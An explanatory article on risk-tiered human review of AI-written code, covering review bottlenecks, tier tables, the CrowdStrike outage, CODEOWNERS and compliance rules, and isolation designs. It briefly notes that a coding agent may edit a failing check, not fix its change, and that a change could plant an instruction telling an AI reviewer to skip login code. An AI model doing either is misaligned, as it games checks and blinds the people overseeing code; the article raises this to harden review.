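# Risk-tiered human review of AI-generated code

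## Why code review no longer keeps up with AI-written changes

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program before it takes effect. In risk-tiered review, how closely people read an edit depends on how much harm it could do. An engineer who knows the area studies dangerous edits closely, while harmless ones go through automated checks and get a quick look from a colleague or no human review. Software organisations are interested in this approach because AI coding agents, which are programs built on large language models that can write, run and repair code with little supervision, now produce more code than their engineers can read.

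### What happens to a change

Reviewers assess code one change at a time. A change is a proposed edit to a codebase that its author submits for review as a whole. It may touch a single character or several hundred files. GitHub, the best-known host for shared code, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the path a change takes at Meta, and many other organisations follow a similar one. The author describes the change and how to test it, then asks one or more colleagues for a review. Automated tests run. Reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises, until the reviewers accept the change or the author abandons it. An accepted change merges into the shared codebase. The new version then goes out in stages, first to a small group of machines or users (the "canary") and then to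 more and more of them, while engineers watch the logs. If something breaks, they roll back the release or revert the change (undo it after the merge). A production incident is a failure in the live system serious enough for the organisation to record it formally.

These steps catch different faults. Automated tests find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for. A staged rollout limits a fault's blast radius (how much of the system and how many users it can affect), but it depends on symptoms, and some faults have none. A crash appears in the logs within minutes, while a mistake in the permission rules that lets one customer open another's invoices can look like ordinary traffic for months. In review, a person who understands the system asks whether the change does what it should and whether anybody should have made it at all.

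Reviewers also do more than find faults. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, list knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance among the purposes of review. At Meta, engineers work in one very large shared codebase and use review to keep their changes consistent with one another. Adams and colleagues add that developers hold themselves to higher standards when they know a peer will look at their code. Approval also makes a second person accountable for a change, someone who can answer questions about it if it fails. Removing people from review loses some of these benefits even when the code has no faults.

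### More code, much the same number of readers

At Meta, the number of significant lines in the average change merged by a human author rose 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly three times as many lines per developer as a year before, but this is only a rough estimate because the two measures may not cover exactly the same changes. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

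Meta is a single company with its own tools and habits. The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), who used records from Jellyfish, a platform that engineering organisations use to monitor their own activity. Because firms adopted AI agents at different dates, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in firms that had adopted agents with changes over the same period in firms that had not yet done so, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. After adoption, lines of code rose 30%, commits (saved sets of edits) 20% and pull requests 23%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The rate at which firms completed planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change.

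TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a change to merging it, the period when review happens, rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Comments per change rose 35%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for revision nearly doubled. Reviewers had more changes to review, and each one took more work. With 23% more changes and 35% more comments on each, the total number of comments rose by about two-thirds. People still wrote most of these comments, though AI reviewers accounted for 23.3% of all comments by March 2026, according to UA.News.

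Those percentages come from a version of the paper with data up to March 2026. In November, Chen and Stratton released a new version with data up to August 2026, covering 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, so the exact effect sizes may have changed. The diagnosis still seems to hold. In an essay the same week, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) had argued that developers were producing code faster than they could read it. He found that the new version supported this main argument but conceded that it proved another of his claims wrong.

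*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Mert Demirer and his co-authors, studies more than 100,000 GitHub developers and also finds that the gains from AI tools shrink at later stages of development. Successive generations of tools raised commits by a cumulative 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Using an economic model, the study attributes this decline to human bottlenecks in the later stages, which include launching a product as well as review. Faster review alone would probably not recover all of the lost gains.

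LinearB, which sells tools for measuring the productivity of software teams, examined 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. It found that agent-written changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. Even in the best-performing organisations, 79% of agent-written changes merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of human-written ones. Part of the trouble is that when an agent works on its own, there may be nobody responsible for seeing the change through.

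The other is the LeadDev survey of November 2026, sponsored by CodeRabbit, a vendor of AI code review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown in size. Review cycles had slowed down for 38% of respondents and sped up for 25%. These are opinions, and the sponsor gains if readers believe them, but they point in the same direction as Chen and Stratton's measurements.

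The overload is uneven, however. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou at Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025, in public projects with some following. The median project received one or two in those three months, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Most of these projects were not overloaded, yet in 78.9% of cases one developer read the agent's code, fixed it where necessary and merged it without anyone else involved. This was true even of the most active small teams.

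Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes, so the open-source records don't show review simply collapsing. They also found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. A claim that "humans review 86% of agent changes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who those humans are.

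AI agents can write so much code that reviewers cannot read all of it, however careful they are. One engineer supervised the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. An engineer reading 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need 134 working days, more than half a year, to read it all. At that reading speed, a team's backlog of unread code grows without limit once agents produce more than about 4,000 lines a day for each full-time reader. Whoever supervises at Bun's pace has to rely on tests, on comparing the new program's behaviour with the old one's, and on choosing which parts to read.

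### What an organisation can do about it

The least disruptive option is to keep reviewing every change but spend less time on each. A human still approves every change, people still see what is happening across the system, and nobody has to decide in advance which changes are dangerous. Many teams probably do this already. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges, but 58% said they understand the intent of the code and not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that nobody can read it all line by line, "so people skim". But skimming reduces attention everywhere, including the few places where a missed line could be ruinous.

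Adding reviewers keeps reviews thorough and spreads knowledge of the code to more people. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, the share of employees who took part in review rose 14%, but the time to merge still rose 49% (it might have risen further without them). Extra reviewers help less than one would hope, because a useful reviewer has to know the system. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's architectural impact and blast radius.

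A third response is to stop requiring human review. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) traces the practice to Michael Fagan's formal inspections of 1976 and argues that agents can serve every stated goal of review more cheaply and at higher volume than people can. Monperrus also argues that the common arrangement of having agents write code and humans approve it is a dead end, because it neither gives real assurance nor keeps pace with the agents' output.

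The figures above give the second claim considerable support, but that claim is an argument against making people read everything, and it leaves open whether they should read some things. The first claim is harder to accept as it stands. Accountability is one goal of review, and an agent cannot be answerable for a failure in the way an employee can. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% said the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it, so opinion is not settled. Review by agents may also lack independence. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, and an agent that misunderstood the task when writing may well misunderstand it again when checking.

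Teams can also accept fewer changes for review. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust and sometimes stops accepting pull requests for a period. This protects reviewers without requiring a new way to assess risk. It suits volunteers with no obligation to accept anyone's code, but it will appeal less to a company that has paid for agents in order to ship more software.

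Tiering uses about the same total reviewer time but divides it differently. Suppose a team has 20 reviewer-hours a week and 100 changes. Divided equally, each change gets 12 minutes. If ten of the changes could do serious harm, the team can spend an hour and a half on each of them and still have five hours for the other ninety. Gill favours sorting changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread, regardless of who wrote the code. He says CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. Meta has built an automated system that approves some of its low-risk changes.

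The arithmetic only works if the team can pick out the ten. Tiered review assumes that most serious faults come from changes that a person or program can recognise as dangerous beforehand, but 68% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. When the assumption fails, the result is an escape, a serious fault that passes its tier's review and reaches production. Human reviewers have fewer chances to catch a fault in a low tier.

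### Three changes and three tiers

A tier is a risk class that determines how much review a change gets before release and who does the review. For example, a company that runs an online bookkeeping service might receive three changes in one morning.

The first change corrects a spelling mistake on a help page. If the change is wrong, a customer sees an odd word. Automated checks confirm that it touches only that page's text and that the site still builds, and it merges at once. The company may have someone glance over a batch of such changes on Friday. Human review after the merge is called deferred review.

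The second change adds 600 lines of new code for a report page that charts a customer's monthly spending. A wrong chart or a slow page would annoy people, but the page only reads data and the company can switch it off. One colleague reviews the general approach and the query that fetches the data, and relies on tests for most of the layout code.

The third change alters two lines in the check that runs when a customer logs in. A mistake here could let a stranger into every account. Login is a sensitive area, meaning a part of the code, configuration or data where a fault could cause serious harm. Permissions, payments and deployment scripts are also sensitive areas. The check has a code owner, a person or team who must approve changes to its files. The owner reads both lines and the surrounding code, looks for ways to bypass the check, and asks for a slow rollout.

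The least consequential and the most dangerous of these changes are both tiny, and the 600-line change falls between them in risk. A change's size largely determines how long it takes to read, but is a poor guide to how closely someone should read it. The tiers also depend on facts about the system that do not appear in the change itself. If each page, rather than the database, had to keep customers' records apart, a mistake in the report page's query could expose one customer's accounts to another, and the report page would belong in the same tier as the login check.

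Matching review to risk is an older idea than AI coding. IT service management, the discipline of running an organisation's computer systems, has long recognised "standard changes". These are routine, low-risk procedures, such as installing an approved program on a laptop, that the organisation approves once as a type so that staff need not seek approval each time. A closer precedent is Ship/Show/Ask, which Rouan Wilsenach described in 2021. It gives programmers three ways to handle a change. They can "ship" it, which means merging it without review. They can "show" it by opening a pull request, merging as soon as the automated checks pass, and letting colleagues comment afterwards. Or they can "ask", which means waiting for colleagues' views before merging.

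AI agents weaken an assumption behind both standard changes and Ship/Show/Ask. A standard change is safe to approve in advance because the procedure is the same every time, but an agent given the same instruction twice may write different code. Ship/Show/Ask relies on the author to know when to ask for review, but the person who submits an agent's change may not have read it.

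## Sorting code and changes by what could go wrong

An organisation that cannot leave this judgement to the author has to decide beforehand which kinds of change need close reading. It can do so with a tier table, a page or two that lists kinds of change and the review each one gets. A team that wrote the table by marking the folders that feel important would miss a lot, because some of the most dangerous parts of a system are settings and scripts that nobody thinks about until they fail.

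### From unacceptable failures to four tiers

A safer method starts with the damage a failure could do. Suppose the team behind an online shop asks finance and customer service, as well as the engineers, which failures the business could not accept. The answers might be that a stranger gets into customers' accounts, the shop charges people the wrong amount, it loses orders for good, it cannot take orders for an hour, or an attacker's code goes out in a release.

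The team then traces each failure back to whatever could cause it. If a customer is charged twice, the code that calls the payment company is an obvious possible cause, but it might be the only one of the five causes described here that is in a folder called "payments". A configuration file sets how long the shop waits for an answer before it tries again, and too short a wait could send the same charge twice. A data migration, which is a script that alters the live database, could remove the rule that forbids two payments for one order. The payment company's software library is a dependency (outside code that the shop's own code relies on), and a new version may handle repeated requests differently. The build script, which assembles the program for release, could include settings meant for testing.

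In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks assesses AI-written code by the probability of a fault, its impact and its detectability (the chance that somebody will catch it). To judge impact, she considers, among other things, whether she would be called out in the middle of the night. Her related essay "To vibe or not to vibe" combines the three factors into a sliding scale. According to Programmer DD's *When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?*, code needs no review at the end of the scale where faults are unlikely, harmless and easy to spot, while code at the other end needs intensive review and a fallback plan. Most work falls between the two.

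Böckeler was writing for a developer judging a particular piece of code. A tier table applies the same judgement to a whole class of changes, and it needs a fourth factor, reversibility. Reverting a bad page layout restores the old one, but reverting a faulty permission check only stops the leak and doesn't recover customer data that strangers have already copied.

Multiplying the factors together can rank a less severe problem above a more severe one. Failure mode and effects analysis, a method manufacturers have used for decades, traditionally scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 each and multiplies the three. A login flaw with scores of 10, 2 and 5 gets 100, while a slow search page with scores of 4, 7 and 4 gets 112 and so receives attention first. The car industry's 2019 handbook for the method replaced the multiplication with a priority table that puts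 severity first.

The shop can similarly use impact to set the starting tier, then raise the tier by one if the harm could go unnoticed for more than a day or if a revert would not undo it. Probability counts least at this stage because the team knows least about it, though statistical models can later estimate it from past incidents. The result might look like this.

| Tier | Changes in the online shop | Worst plausible outcome | Noticing and undoing it | Review before release |
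|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Login and permissions; payment code and settings; migrations that delete or rewrite data; new outside libraries; build and deployment scripts | Strangers read customers' accounts, or money or orders go missing | May take weeks to notice; a revert leaves much of the harm in place | Code owner and a second specialist read everything; slow rollout |
| 3 | Checkout pages; stock reservation; delivery options | The shop stops taking orders or sells goods it does not have | Noticed within hours; a revert stops it | Code owner reads the whole change |
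| 2 | Search ranking; product pages; reports that only read data | Some customers are annoyed and some sales lost | Noticed within a day; easy to switch off | One colleague reads the approach and the riskier parts |
| 1 | Wording of help pages; images; comments in code | Something looks wrong | Harmless until somebody corrects it | Automated checks; a person reads a sample later |

A change that touches several classes takes the highest tier among them. People will disagree about which tier some classes belong in. The page that explains the returns policy is only text, but a wrong sentence there could commit the shop to refunds it never meant to offer, so the team may prefer to put it in tier 2 and have a lawyer review it.

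Other published schemes sort by the kind of software instead. *Is vibe coding ready for prime time*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives its green light to uses such as internal tools, non-production scripts and prototypes. That is reasonable for an internal tool that charts last week's sales, but it is a mistake for the one the shop's staff use to issue refunds, which belongs in tier 4 whoever uses it because it moves money.

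Before relying on the table, the team can test it against the last year's production incidents by finding the change that caused each one and looking up which tier it would have been in. An incident caused by a tier 1 or 2 change suggests that the table puts that class of change in the wrong tier.

### How CrowdStrike misgraded a class of change

The most expensive known example of a type of change being put in the wrong risk tier comes from CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon sensor runs inside the core of the Windows operating system and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike sent its customers two kinds of update. It tested new versions of the sensor's code extensively and released them in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. "Rapid Response Content", the data files that define which suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for, passed through an automated validator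 and then went to all customers at once, and they could not delay it.

On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024, a type of detection rule defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so the sensor had never tried to read it. The new file required a specific match there, so the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had let the file through because it was also written for 21 values.

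By the four factors, content updates were poor candidates for light treatment. Their impact was as large as the code's because they controlled the behavior of the same privileged program. A fault was easy to notice but very hard to reverse. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so somebody had to go to them and delete the file by hand. Only the probability of a fault looked low. CrowdStrike said it had relied on earlier testing of the rule type, on the validator and on the success of previous files.

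The process was lighter because attackers change their methods quickly, and each hour of delay leaves customers exposed. It isn't clear that closer reading would have helped, because the file looked like an ordinary detection rule and half of the fault lay in code that had shipped months before. A staged release would very probably have helped, since the first few hundred machines would have crashed within minutes. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for content updates, along with a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of its inputs. So a tier has to determine how a change is released as well as who reads it. For the shop, the nearest equivalent is a file of prices or feature switches that the live program reads every minute. The person editing it sees it as data, but a mistake in it may stop the checkout just as a mistake in code can.

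### Turning the table into rules

A table that depends on people remembering it will fail on busy days. Hosting services can enforce much of it automatically, starting with the location of the files. On GitHub a team writes a file named CODEOWNERS, in which each line pairs a pattern of file names with the people or teams responsible for them. If an administrator switches on the matching requirement, a change to those files cannot merge until an owner approves it. The shop's first attempt might read:

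```
*              @shop/developers
/login/        @shop/security
/payments/     @shop/payments
*.json         @shop/catalogue
```

When several patterns match one file, the last takes precedence, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. The file `/payments/limits.json` matches the first, third and fourth lines, so it belongs to the catalogue team, and the payments team has no say over its own limits. Putting broad patterns at the top and sensitive folders at the bottom fixes this.

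Several other details can lower a file's protection. If a line lists two teams, approval from either one is enough. If a pattern has no owner after it, anyone with permission to edit the repository can approve changes to the matching files. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the line names a team that does not exist or lacks access. Renaming a team could therefore leave the login code without an owner, so the shop would benefit from checking the ownership file for errors on a schedule.

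GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter setting for the top tier, which lets an organisation require a fixed number of approvals from a given team for given files across all its repositories. Its examples are a review by the data platform team for every change to a database script, and two reviews by the security team for changes to authentication. If two of these rules cover the same file, a change must satisfy both, whereas in CODEOWNERS a careless later rule can cancel an earlier one. For files that should hardly ever change, GitHub's *About rulesets* describes a setting for private and internal repositories that blocks any upload that touches a listed path.

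Patterns of this kind only look at where a file sits, and code in a harmless folder may still be able to affect a dangerous one. The team therefore also needs triggers on what a change contains. A small script runs on every change, compares the old and new text, and raises the tier when it finds something on a list. For the shop the list might include:

- a new entry in the file that names the outside libraries
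- any added, altered or deleted call to the function that checks a user's permissions
- a database command that drops a table or a column
- a new connection to an outside server
- a test that the change deletes or switches off

A script that flags changes for review should search deleted lines as well as added ones, because removing an old permission check is more dangerous than adding a new one. Triggers also miss whatever the people who wrote them did not foresee, such as a second permission function added later under another name. They raise false alarms too, and if half of all changes set one off, reviewers will start to approve flagged changes without reading them carefully. The team should therefore drop triggers that never lead to a finding.

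All these rules are themselves stored in files and settings, and anyone who can edit them can lower the tier of everything else. An agent that cannot get its change past a failing check may edit the check instead. CODEOWNERS is partly protected, because GitHub applies the version already in the main codebase and ignores any edits to it in the incoming change. But once an edit to the file has merged, it applies to every later change, so GitHub recommends giving the file its own owner. The trigger script and the files that run the automated tests also need owners.

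The instructions for AI reviewers are more exposed to tampering. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can comment on changes, and teams guide it with instruction files kept beside the code. Since July 2026 it has taken those instructions from the incoming change, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026), so that developers can try out new wording before they merge it. A single change could therefore weaken the login code and add an instruction for Copilot not to comment on login code.

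That mattered less while Copilot could only comment. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in which administrators can let it approve changes too. The feature is off by default. Before turning it on, an organization should require a human owner to approve every edit to the instruction files, and should not count Copilot's approval on tier 4 changes.

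### Floors set by outside rules

A team can grade most changes as it likes, but some outside rules set a minimum regardless of how risky the team thinks a change is.

For the shop, the first is PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card payments. Its current version requires a review of custom-written software for security flaws before release. An organisation may use automated tools for this, but if it reviews by hand, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and management must approve the result. A separate requirement demands documented approval by authorised people for changes to live systems within the standard's scope. Before anyone automates approval of tier 1 changes, the shop should ask its assessor whether one approval can cover a whole class of them. The standard also covers scripts that run on the payment page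 in the customer's browser, so a visitor counter that the marketing team adds to the checkout has a compliance floor, even though it may look like a tier 1 change to them.

Companies with shares listed in the United States must also comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX). Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and auditors test whether those controls work. Where software calculates revenue, auditors want to know that nobody can alter the calculation unnoticed. Although the act doesn't mention code review, they commonly ask for evidence that someone authorised and tested each change and that no developer could put their own code into the live system alone. In practice, these checks are the minimum for the shop's order total, tax and refund code, but they don't apply to the search page.

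The third rule comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary framework for protecting software against tampering. Its source track grades how well an organisation controls its code. The highest level, Level 4, requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, which is a version of the code under these controls. The two can be the person who uploads the change and one reviewer, or two reviewers.

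Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who set an agent to work is often the only person who examines its change. Under this wording, only one person has then agreed to the change, whether the agent uploads it under the developer's name or uses its own account and the developer reviews it. An organisation that claims Level 4 for a codebase therefore cannot have a tier that skips independent human review on its protected branches. To have such a tier, it would have to limit the claim to the repositories that hold its sensitive code.

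### Whether AI authorship should raise the tier

None of the criteria so far depends on who or what wrote the change. Many engineers feel that this should matter, and in March 2026 Amazon seemed to have adopted a rule based on it. Its shopping site had suffered several serious failures, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relied on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Techzine reported that an internal briefing had described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes".

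Amazon disputes nearly all of this. In a correction on its website, it calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It acknowledges that one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. But it says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

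The public record doesn't settle the matter. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an early version of the meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. She also cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for releases affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

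Adding friction to changes in critical parts is a different policy from requiring sign-off on AI-assisted changes, as Amazon's account of the incident shows. In that account, an engineer acted on bad advice from a chatbot. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied, because there was none, and a rule about AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had disclosed using the chatbot. A rule about critical parts would have caught the change if it touched one. A similar point applies to an earlier incident at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025, when, according to Techzine, engineers had let the AI tool Kiro make certain changes. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that Amazon attributed the disruption to a user's mistake in configuring access controls. Access controls belong in the top tier whether the tool or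 the user caused the disruption.

Amazon's later guidance leans the same way. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), published in October 2026, contains a memo that urges the company's engineers to use AI but makes long-term outcomes the measure of their work. The memo is about the engineer's job, not approvals. However, it deliberately leaves good AI practice undefined, on the grounds that any definition would look antiquated within a year, and an approval rule tied to today's tools would presumably age as fast.

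Authorship would belong in the table if AI-written changes were more dangerous than human ones of the same kind. The following two studies do not establish this, although their figures, like many others, seem to. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks in which a known type of security flaw was possible, and found such a flaw in 45% of the results. This shows that AI code needs checking, but not that it needs more checking than human code, because Veracode did not give the tasks to people. In December 2025 the review vendor CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests and counted an average of 10.83 problems in the AI-assisted ones and 6.45 in the human ones, or about 1.7 times as many per change. If the AI-assisted changes were also about 1.7 times as long, there would be no difference per line.

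*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) comes closer to a fair test. It compared functions written by people with functions that three models wrote for the same purposes, using more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security flaws. Differences in the size of changes cannot explain much of this gap, because the study compared single functions. However, the models were older than today's, and they wrote each function in isolation, without the tests and repeated attempts that coding agents now have.

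A tier table needs a comparison that holds constant both the size of a change and its location in a live system, and none of these does. Such a test would match each agent-written change with a human-written one of similar length in the same folder and then count the incidents. The results would still be hard to interpret, because teams may give agents easier work, and reviewers may read agents' changes more suspiciously and so remove more faults before release. Both would make agents look safer. On present evidence, agent authorship probably carries some extra risk, at least for security, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much remains after accounting for size and location.

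Another worry is that one tool can make the same mistake many times. A flaw in Lovable, a service that builds applications from written descriptions, left the databases of more than 170 applications open to anyone, according to TechTarget. Human programmers forget access rules too, but 170 separate teams would be unlikely to forget the same one in the same way. A single incident can't show how common such flaws are. It supports requiring human review of the particular weak spot, here the rules on who may read a database, more than it supports a general suspicion of AI code.

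Reviewers already treat AI-written changes differently from human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. It asked how likely they were to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks, first for a human-written change and then for an AI-written one. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

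| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| Added tests | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| Restructuring with no change in behaviour | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| Performance | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Complex new features | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The type of change affects acceptance much more than whether a human or AI wrote it. Acceptance of human-written changes is 78 percentage points lower for security code than for cleanup, while AI authorship never reduces acceptance by more than 33 points. For the riskiest changes, authorship hardly matters because reviewers want an explanation from everyone. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the measured gaps between human-written and AI-written changes may be too large, because the question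 about AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Respondents also reported only what they would do, so the results don't show which changes turned out to be faulty.

Authorship matters most when code is restructured. Automated checks test only some of the code's behaviour, so the reviewer has to rely partly on the developer's assurance that it behaves as before. That assurance is less reliable when the developer has not read the code. The same reasoning applies to any class of change that is in a low tier because of the author's assurance. The shop could put restructuring in tier 2 when it is done by someone who knows the code, and in tier 3 when an agent did the work and no person can explain it.

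For everything else, the respondents mostly wanted AI-written changes to be better prepared. Before starting a review, 56.9% looked for a clear description of the change's purpose, and 41.8% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Half put off reviewing very large changes that nobody had split into parts. Asked to propose a rule for their teams, a third of those who gave a usable answer wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback note with every database migration. Only 15.2% proposed sending risky AI-written changes to particular experts or other responsible people, which a tier table would also do for risky human-written changes.

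A blanket rule that AI authorship raises the tier also works poorly in a company where agents contribute to nearly every change. It raises nearly all changes by one tier, so it doesn't help distinguish between them, and it gives engineers a reason not to disclose the tools they used. The company would do better to ask for a named person who can explain the change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and to raise the change one tier when there isn't one.

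## Drawing boundaries in the software so that low-risk changes stay low-risk

A team can safely put a class of changes in a low tier only if something other than the reviewer limits what those changes can break. The limit might be a database that blocks access to other customers' records, or a release process that shows a faulty page to fifty people before fifty thousand. If the only protection is that a colleague would probably notice the mistake, light review removes that protection.

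One way to test an entry in the tier table is to imagine the worst change that could be classified under it, written by an agent that completely misunderstood the task, and ask what would stop that change.

### One report page, two designs

Take the report page in the online bookkeeping service, which charts a customer's monthly spending, and suppose it also lists the expenses underneath. In the first design, the page holds a database password that can read every table, and its query has to pick out the right customer:

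```
SELECT date, description, amount
FROM expenses
WHERE customer_id = 4821
  AND category = 'travel'
```

Someone asks for hotel bills to appear as well, and an agent adds a fifth line to the query, `OR category = 'hotels'`. SQL, the language of database queries, applies AND before OR, so the query now returns customer 4821's travel expenses and every customer's hotel bills. The page still loads, and a test database with a single customer gives the right answer. A reviewer would see one added line on a page that only reads data.

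In the second design, the page has no database password. It calls a small expenses service, which identifies the customer from the login session and returns only that customer's rows. The page can filter those rows but cannot retrieve anyone else's. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, offers a similar protection called row-level security, in which an administrator attaches a rule to the table and the database applies it to each query. Under such a rule, even the faulty query above returns only customer 4821's bills.

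This protection can fail in several ways. If the service accepts a customer number from the page instead of reading it from the session, a faulty page can send the wrong number. By default, PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from the row rules, so a page that logs in as the owner bypasses them. The page can also expose data that the service returned correctly. If it saves finished charts in a cache that all customers share and labels them only by month, the next customer to open the page may see somebody else's spending. The team has to prevent these failures before it puts the page in tier 2.

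The second design concentrates the danger in the expenses service but doesn't remove it. That service might be 200 lines long and change twice a year, and it belongs in tier 4. If the company has thirty pages that show customer data, the first design has thirty places where one bad line can expose everybody's data, and the second has one.

### A small trusted core

In security engineering, the trusted computing base, or trusted core, is the part of a system that must be correct for the system to be secure. Mistakes elsewhere, even many of them, don't let an attacker in. The smaller the core, the more closely people can read it.

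OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to remote machines, is the classic case. Its server needs full control of the machine to start sessions for any user, but it also has to interpret messages from strangers who have not yet proved who they are. When one process did both jobs, a mistake in reading a message could give a stranger control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) described how they split the program, a technique called privilege separation. A privileged process, the monitor, performs the few operations that need full rights, and a second process handles the stranger's messages. According to OpenSSH's documentation, this second process runs under an account created for the purpose and sees only an empty directory until the login succeeds, so an attacker who takes it over gains very little.

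Provos and colleagues found that the split would have prevented known vulnerabilities in earlier versions, including some still undiscovered when they built it. Tiering needs limits like this because they work even on faults that no reviewer has found.

The split does not help when the fault is in the core, and code can be part of the core without looking like it. In July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw that could let a stranger take full control of many OpenSSH servers. A 2020 revision had accidentally removed a safeguard from logging code that the privileged part of the program called. Changes to any code the core calls have to be in the core's tier, even a tidy-up of log messages, which most teams would put in a low tier.

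Larger systems apply the same idea with separate processes and networks. The operating system gives each process its own memory, and network rules determine which services can connect to which. A help-page server with no connection to the payment database cannot read it, however bad the server's code is. Isolation usually fails where the two sides share something. Two services that log in to a database with the same password have the same rights, even if the architecture diagram shows them as separate. A slow query from the report page can tie up every database connection and stop customers from paying, even though it breaks no access rule. So isolation also requires separate passwords and a limit on how much of each shared resource a service can use.

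### Interfaces that rule out a kind of fault

A boundary can also limit what code programmers can write. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google's security engineers do this. Kern calls an operation risky if it is safe only under some condition that the programmer must ensure. Running text as a database query is risky because it is safe only if no untrusted person has supplied part of the text. Otherwise a customer could type a database command into a search box and the database would run it, an attack known as SQL injection.

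This kind of risk spreads, as Kern shows with a function called `getWidgetsBy` that pastes whatever it receives into a query. That makes the function risky too, and programmers call it from all over the codebase. To judge any one call, a reviewer has to trace where the text came from, perhaps through several other files. Every call would need the top tier in a tier table.

Kern's remedy is the safe abstraction, a module whose public functions impose no such condition on the programmer and whose internal code meets the conditions of any risky operation it contains. For database queries, the module can accept only a special type of value, which programmers can build from text written in the program itself. Customers' input is passed separately, as data. If an agent writes code that passes a customer's text as a query, the program does not compile. Experts still have to reason carefully about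 the module's internal code, but Kern says such modules are usually a small and stable part of the program.

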